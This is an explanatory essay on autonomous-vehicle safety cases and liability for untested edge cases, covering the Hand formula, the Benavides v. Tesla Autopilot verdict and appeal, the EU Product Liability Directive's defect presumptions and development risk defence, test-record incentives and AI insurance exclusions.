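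Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to strengthen safety cases. Its users have to write down "defeaters", specific reasons why an argument might be wrong, and answer each one. An obvious defeater for the school-bus claim would be "These results come from the previous software release". Writing defeaters down makes it harder to overlook a doubt that somebody has raised. But the manufacturer's engineers still write most of them, so an independent assessor should be able to add some and demand an answer.

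Under a proposal from the Netherlands, authorities would regulate how a company manages data, training, testing and changes to its models, and would not have to approve each model update again. This would save a lot of work and is reasonable for minor updates, but it is risky for edge cases. D'Amour's 50 image classifiers differed on unusual pictures even though they came from an identical process, and an audit of that process would have passed them all.

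Regulators can make a fixed test harder to train for by drawing its details at random from a published range. On the day of a school-bus test, an inspector might randomly choose the bus's position, the light and how much of the stop arm is visible. A manufacturer could still train on the whole range, but its car would then have learned to wait for buses in all those conditions, which is what the regulator wants. American law probably permits this, since a manufacturer can test across the same range beforehand. Secret tests would be much harder to reconcile with the duty to let manufacturers verify compliance.

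Randomising test details doesn't help with situations nobody thought to include, and a safety case is better suited to those. But many of the recorded failures involved school buses, ambulances and people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, all of which regulators can test for today. Consumer Reports therefore argues that submitting a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting enforceable standards. With a school-bus test, a regulator can check on a track whether the car waits for the bus, without relying on the manufacturer's safety case.

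## Who is liable when an untested situation causes harm?

A car that passes every test a regulator sets can still injure someone in a situation nobody tested, and a court may then have to decide whether its maker should pay. The fact that the maker had never seen such a situation can be a good defence against a claim of carelessness. It is a much weaker defence where producers have to pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless.

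### Negligence, strict liability and foreseeability

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is what the precaution would have cost, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a carmaker could have taught its sign reader the quay sign for €100,000. If there was a 5 per cent chance that one of its cars would otherwise drive into a harbour, at a cost of €10 million, then P · L is €500,000 and the carmaker should have spent the money.

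If nobody had thought of the situation beforehand, the carmaker's decision looks easier to the jury than it was, because the jury sees only one sign and one cheap remedy. Before the accident, the carmaker had to decide how much to spend searching through thousands of rare situations, most of them harmless.

Negligence normally covers only foreseeable kinds of harm, but the defendant need not have foreseen the exact events. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a case in which a boy played with a paraffin lamp beside a manhole that workers had left unattended. The lamp fell in and caused an explosion that nobody could have predicted, and the boy was severely burned. The court held the workers' employer liable because a child might foreseeably burn himself on a paraffin lamp. By the same reasoning, Cruise would have had trouble excusing its San Francisco accident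 by pointing to the odd chain of events, because moving off with a person under the car is a foreseeable way to hurt someone.

Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: a fault in the manufacture of a single item, a fault in the design of the whole product line, and an inadequate warning. Foreseeability still matters, because courts judge a design by its foreseeable risks and uses.

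### The crash on Card Sound Road

The best-documented application of these rules to driver assistance is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. It kept to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

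The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists facts that both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at that speed, if he had been looking.

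Although a stop sign and a parked car are hardly edge cases, the road was outside Autopilot's operational design domain. The owner's manual said the steering function was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads". This was a two-lane country road, but Tesla's software let drivers switch the function on there.

Tesla also had data on how McGee drove. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and then resuming Autopilot. On his last trip, Autopilot had already locked him out once and was one warning chime away from doing so again. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

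### Was the design defective?

Florida courts use two tests for design defects, and a plaintiff can rely on either or both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. By statute, juries must consider the state of the art when the product was made, not when the accident happened.

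On consumer expectations, the plaintiffs pointed to Tesla's marketing, including a commercial which stated that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, though he also knew that driving safely was his job. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. That share is worrying, but it is not evidence of what an ordinary driver believed.

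The obvious alternative design was a geofence, software that uses the car's position to block a function on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs said Cadillac's Super Cruise already had one. They also argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers' attention better and made the car warn or brake for what it had detected.

Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use such a system. It said that its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped. Tesla also had a good point about causation, because one of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that a geofence would not have kept McGee from accelerating, and people without Autopilot have also crashed at that junction.

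In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom decided that there was enough evidence for a jury, which could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. A product can be a legal cause of an accident without being the only or main cause. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that the claim of inadequate warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

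Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in developing AI might count as such a defect, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from what Tesla intended. The same reasoning would apply to most edge-case failures, since a model that misreads a sign will misread it in every car that runs it. An injured person therefore usually has to argue that the design was defective, which takes expert witnesses and money.

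### The verdict and the appeal

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

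Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had never agreed to use Autopilot.

Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, courts have described the standard as a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom allowed the claim because a jury could find that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted Autopilot but chose not to. A Florida appeals court had refused punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025, calling the system state of the art. Bloom thought the evidence of Tesla's knowledge,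 and of what other carmakers had managed, made this case different.

Later in August, Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee alone had caused the crash and that its warnings were extensive. It also said the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's statements, dissimilar accidents or the company's handling of crash data. Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

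Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. That cap would be about $128 million if the court tripled only Tesla's share of the compensation, but about $387 million if it tripled the full amount, which would leave the $200 million punitive award untouched. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

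The main policy argument for Tesla comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' association and two other groups joined. The Chamber argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding several more, so a company could reduce its risk by offering none. Jurors also tend to judge an old design by what has since become normal. The brief calls the result an "innovation tax".

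This is a fair objection to the demand for automatic braking. In 2019 a car that braked for objects outside its lane might often have braked for nothing, and the vehicle behind could have hit it. The objection is much weaker for the geofence, which would only have applied Tesla's own instructions in the manual about where drivers should use the steering function.

A written design domain can therefore count against a maker that doesn't enforce it. The document shows that the maker knew where its system might fail, and logs of people using the system outside that domain show that misuse was foreseeable. But Benavides is a single verdict under one state's law, and the jury considered the missing geofence along with monitoring, braking and warnings, so the verdict doesn't establish that a missing geofence alone would have made the maker liable.

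### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules dating from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, and the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it. Older products stay under the old rules, so the first court cases under the new ones are probably some way off.

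Software is now explicitly a product (Article 4(1)), and whoever develops it is a manufacturer (Article 4(10)). The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data (Article 6), so someone wrongly refused credit because of a scoring model has no claim under the directive.

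A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7(1)). Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, any ability of the product to keep learning after sale, and any recall (Article 7(2)). They assess the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send software updates still has control (Articles 4(5) and 7(2)(e)).

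Producers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. A European carmaker whose update caused its cars to pass school buses could not escape liability by arguing that the defect was absent when the cars were sold.

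Injured people also get help with evidence. Someone who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to make the producer disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets (Article 9). The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if

- the producer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include duties under the AI Act; or
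- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

A further presumption is meant for complex products. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link need only show that it is likely. An injured pedestrian, for example, would not have to find the fault among a model's billions of parameters. The producer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

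If a court had found the car in Benavides defective under these rules, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation instead of one third. McGee was a third party, and under Article 13(1) a third party's contribution does not reduce what the producer owes the victim. Tesla might have recovered some of the compensation from McGee under national law. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts generally award far less for grief and pain than American juries do.

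### When could nobody have found the defect?

The directive's nearest equivalent to "we had not seen this case" is the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). A producer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes any time after sale when the manufacturer still controlled the product.

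The word "objective" makes this defence narrow. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the old directive to mean the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the producer knew or what its industry usually did. A carmaker therefore can't defend itself by showing that none of its competitors tested quay signs either.

The hardest question is how specifically to describe the defect. Engineers have known for years that image models misread some rare signs, but they may not have known that this model mistakes the quay sign for a parking sign. If the general knowledge is enough to defeat the defence, no developer of a trained model can use it. But if only the specific knowledge counts, the developers who tested least are the most likely to succeed with it.

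An English court faced a similar choice in 2001, in a case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. Under the same reasoning, the defence would rarely succeed for AI. But "some blood carries hepatitis C" is a much more definite warning than "some inputs produce wrong answers", and a court could reasonably reject the defence only if at least the kind of situation that causes the failure was known.

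Even on that reading, the defence would rarely cover an edge case. Finding a fault in software often takes no new science, because anyone who thinks of the input can run it and see what happens. The quay sign appears in published traffic rules and in photographs. For situations that nobody has listed, a claimant could argue that a guided search in a simulator would have found the failure, and the producer would have to prove that it would not.

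The defence is more plausible when knowledge about the world was missing. Suppose a new type of street lamp flickers in a way that blinds a particular camera sensor, and no engineer had described the effect when a car with that sensor went on sale. The carmaker may have a defence for the first accident. Once somebody publishes an explanation, the carmaker will probably lose the defence for later accidents if it can still update the cars.

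Countries may also restrict the defence. Under Article 18, they can keep existing laws that make producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New restrictions must be limited to specific product categories, serve the public interest and be proportionate. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all.

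### One failure, three histories

Suppose a self-driving car misreads the quay sign in fog, drives into the harbour and injures its passenger. The rows of the table differ only in what the maker did before the accident.

| What the maker did | Negligence | Strict liability in Florida | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never imagined the case | Liable if a careful maker would have | Liable if the design was defective by the standards of its time | Liable if the car is defective, unless nobody could have discovered the fault |
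| Imagined it but didn't test | Probably liable if a test was cheap and the danger serious | Same compensation, with some risk of punitive damages | Liable if defective, and the development risk defence is very hard to use |
| Tested it, saw failures and released the car | Liable unless the cost of a remedy outweighed the risk | Same compensation, with the greatest risk of punitive damages | Liable if defective, with no development risk defence |

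A maker that never anticipated the situation has its strongest defence in a negligence claim. It can describe its hazard analysis, its search methods and the thousands of scenarios it tested, and argue that a careful company could have missed this one. That argument would be stronger if a self-driving car had mishandled a canoe in the road than if it had mishandled an official traffic sign.

If an engineer wrote "quay sign in fog?" in a planning document and nobody followed it up, the maker can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable. It might still have had a good reason not to test the case, since no company can test everything on its list. It could show this with a record that ranked the cases by probability and severity and placed this one low. Without such a record, the missing test will look like neglect.

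Now suppose the maker tested 200 foggy scenes with the sign, and the car misread 6. Releasing the car could still be reasonable, because every maker accepts some risk and Florida law doesn't require the safest possible design. The decision is easier to defend if the maker estimated how often cars would encounter the sign in fog and slowed them near open water. If it could have kept the cars away from unguarded quays for a few thousand euros and didn't, a jury might treat the 6 failures as evidence of recklessness.

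An injured passenger in Europe gets much the same compensation in all three histories. If the car was unsafe, the maker's reasons for accepting the risk don't limit the passenger's claim.

### Do test records protect a producer?

Test records can be a producer's best evidence of care, but they can also prove that the producer knew of the danger. The classic American example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. At a trial in the 1970s, the plaintiffs used Ford's crash tests to show that the company had known about the weakness and could have fixed it cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

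Should a company therefore avoid testing for rare failures? Let q be the probability that a particular fault exists, c the cost of testing for it, F the cost of repairing it, L the compensation the maker should expect to pay if the fault stays, and D the extra damages for having known. The expected costs are

don't test: q · L

test, and repair any fault: c + q · F

test, and release the product anyway: c + q · (L + D)

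With q = 10 per cent, L = €20 million, c = €0.5 million and F = €3 million, the company's average cost is €2 million if it doesn't test and €0.8 million if it tests and repairs any fault it finds. The company should test, and D makes no difference because it would repair any fault it found.

If the repair costs €40 million and D is €30 million, testing and repairing costs €4.5 million on average, and testing and releasing costs €5.5 million. Not testing still costs €2 million, so a company that only wants to save money would not test. Punitive damages can therefore discourage testing, but mainly when a repair costs more than the compensation it would save. That should be less common than it sounds, because a maker can often restrict the system's use for less than the repair would cost, for example by geofencing a car instead of making it cope with every country road.

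The calculation also leaves out the risk that a jury could treat a deliberate decision not to test as reckless in itself. Under the EU directive there is no D, so a test result adds little to what the producer would have owed anyway. A producer with no tests also has less evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

Withholding records is a worse strategy than disclosing bad ones. Tesla told the plaintiffs in Benavides that it did not have certain crash data, but an outside researcher retrieved it. In October 2025 Judge Bloom penalised the company for what she called "willful" violations, Electrek reports. In another Florida case, the family of a 19-year-old who died in a crash accuses Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests. The family has asked the court for sanctions that would end the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending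 Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. In Europe, courts presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

Under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise leave dangerous products as they are. Tests done before an accident have no such general protection. The EU directive gives repairs less protection, since courts must consider a recall, although a later improvement does not by itself make the older version defective (Article 7(3)). Extending the American rule to tests might encourage companies to look harder for dangers, but it would also exclude the best evidence against a company that found a danger and ignored it.

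### Contracts and insurance

In the European Union, producers can't use a contract to avoid paying someone their product injures (Article 15), and a bystander like Benavides Leon has signed no contract anyway. Companies can still agree between themselves who bears the loss. For example, a carmaker that buys a sign reader can require the supplier to repay it for any claims the sign reader causes. If the supplier is a small company, the carmaker can instead agree to waive its right to recover the money (Article 12(2)).

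Such an agreement helps only if the supplier can pay, which usually depends on its insurance. Insurers are wary of AI because many failures can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 products, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, it will get about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 130. If all 10,000 run the same model and share one possible fault, the average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer gets none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. An undiscovered edge case is a fault of that kind, and the insurer has no past claims to estimate its probability from.

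Some insurers now exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These would affect a hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters, but might not apply to a model that only reads road signs. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a far broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. A company that buys AI tools may not realise that its ordinary liability policy no longer covers them.

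Test records can help an insurer set a price for cover instead of refusing it, because they show how a producer searched for rare failures and what it found. The producer may hesitate to share these records because a plaintiff might later obtain them. Insurance also won't cover everything. Florida, for example, does not let a company insure itself against punitive damages for its own misconduct.

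Cars are a partial exception, because most countries require motor insurance. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait while experts argue over whether anyone could have discovered the fault.

Under an insurance exclusion, the producer still owes the same amount but has to pay it from its own funds. A large carmaker can survive that, but a small developer may go bankrupt after one serious accident, and the injured person could then get nothing from it. Article 8(5) of the EU directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.
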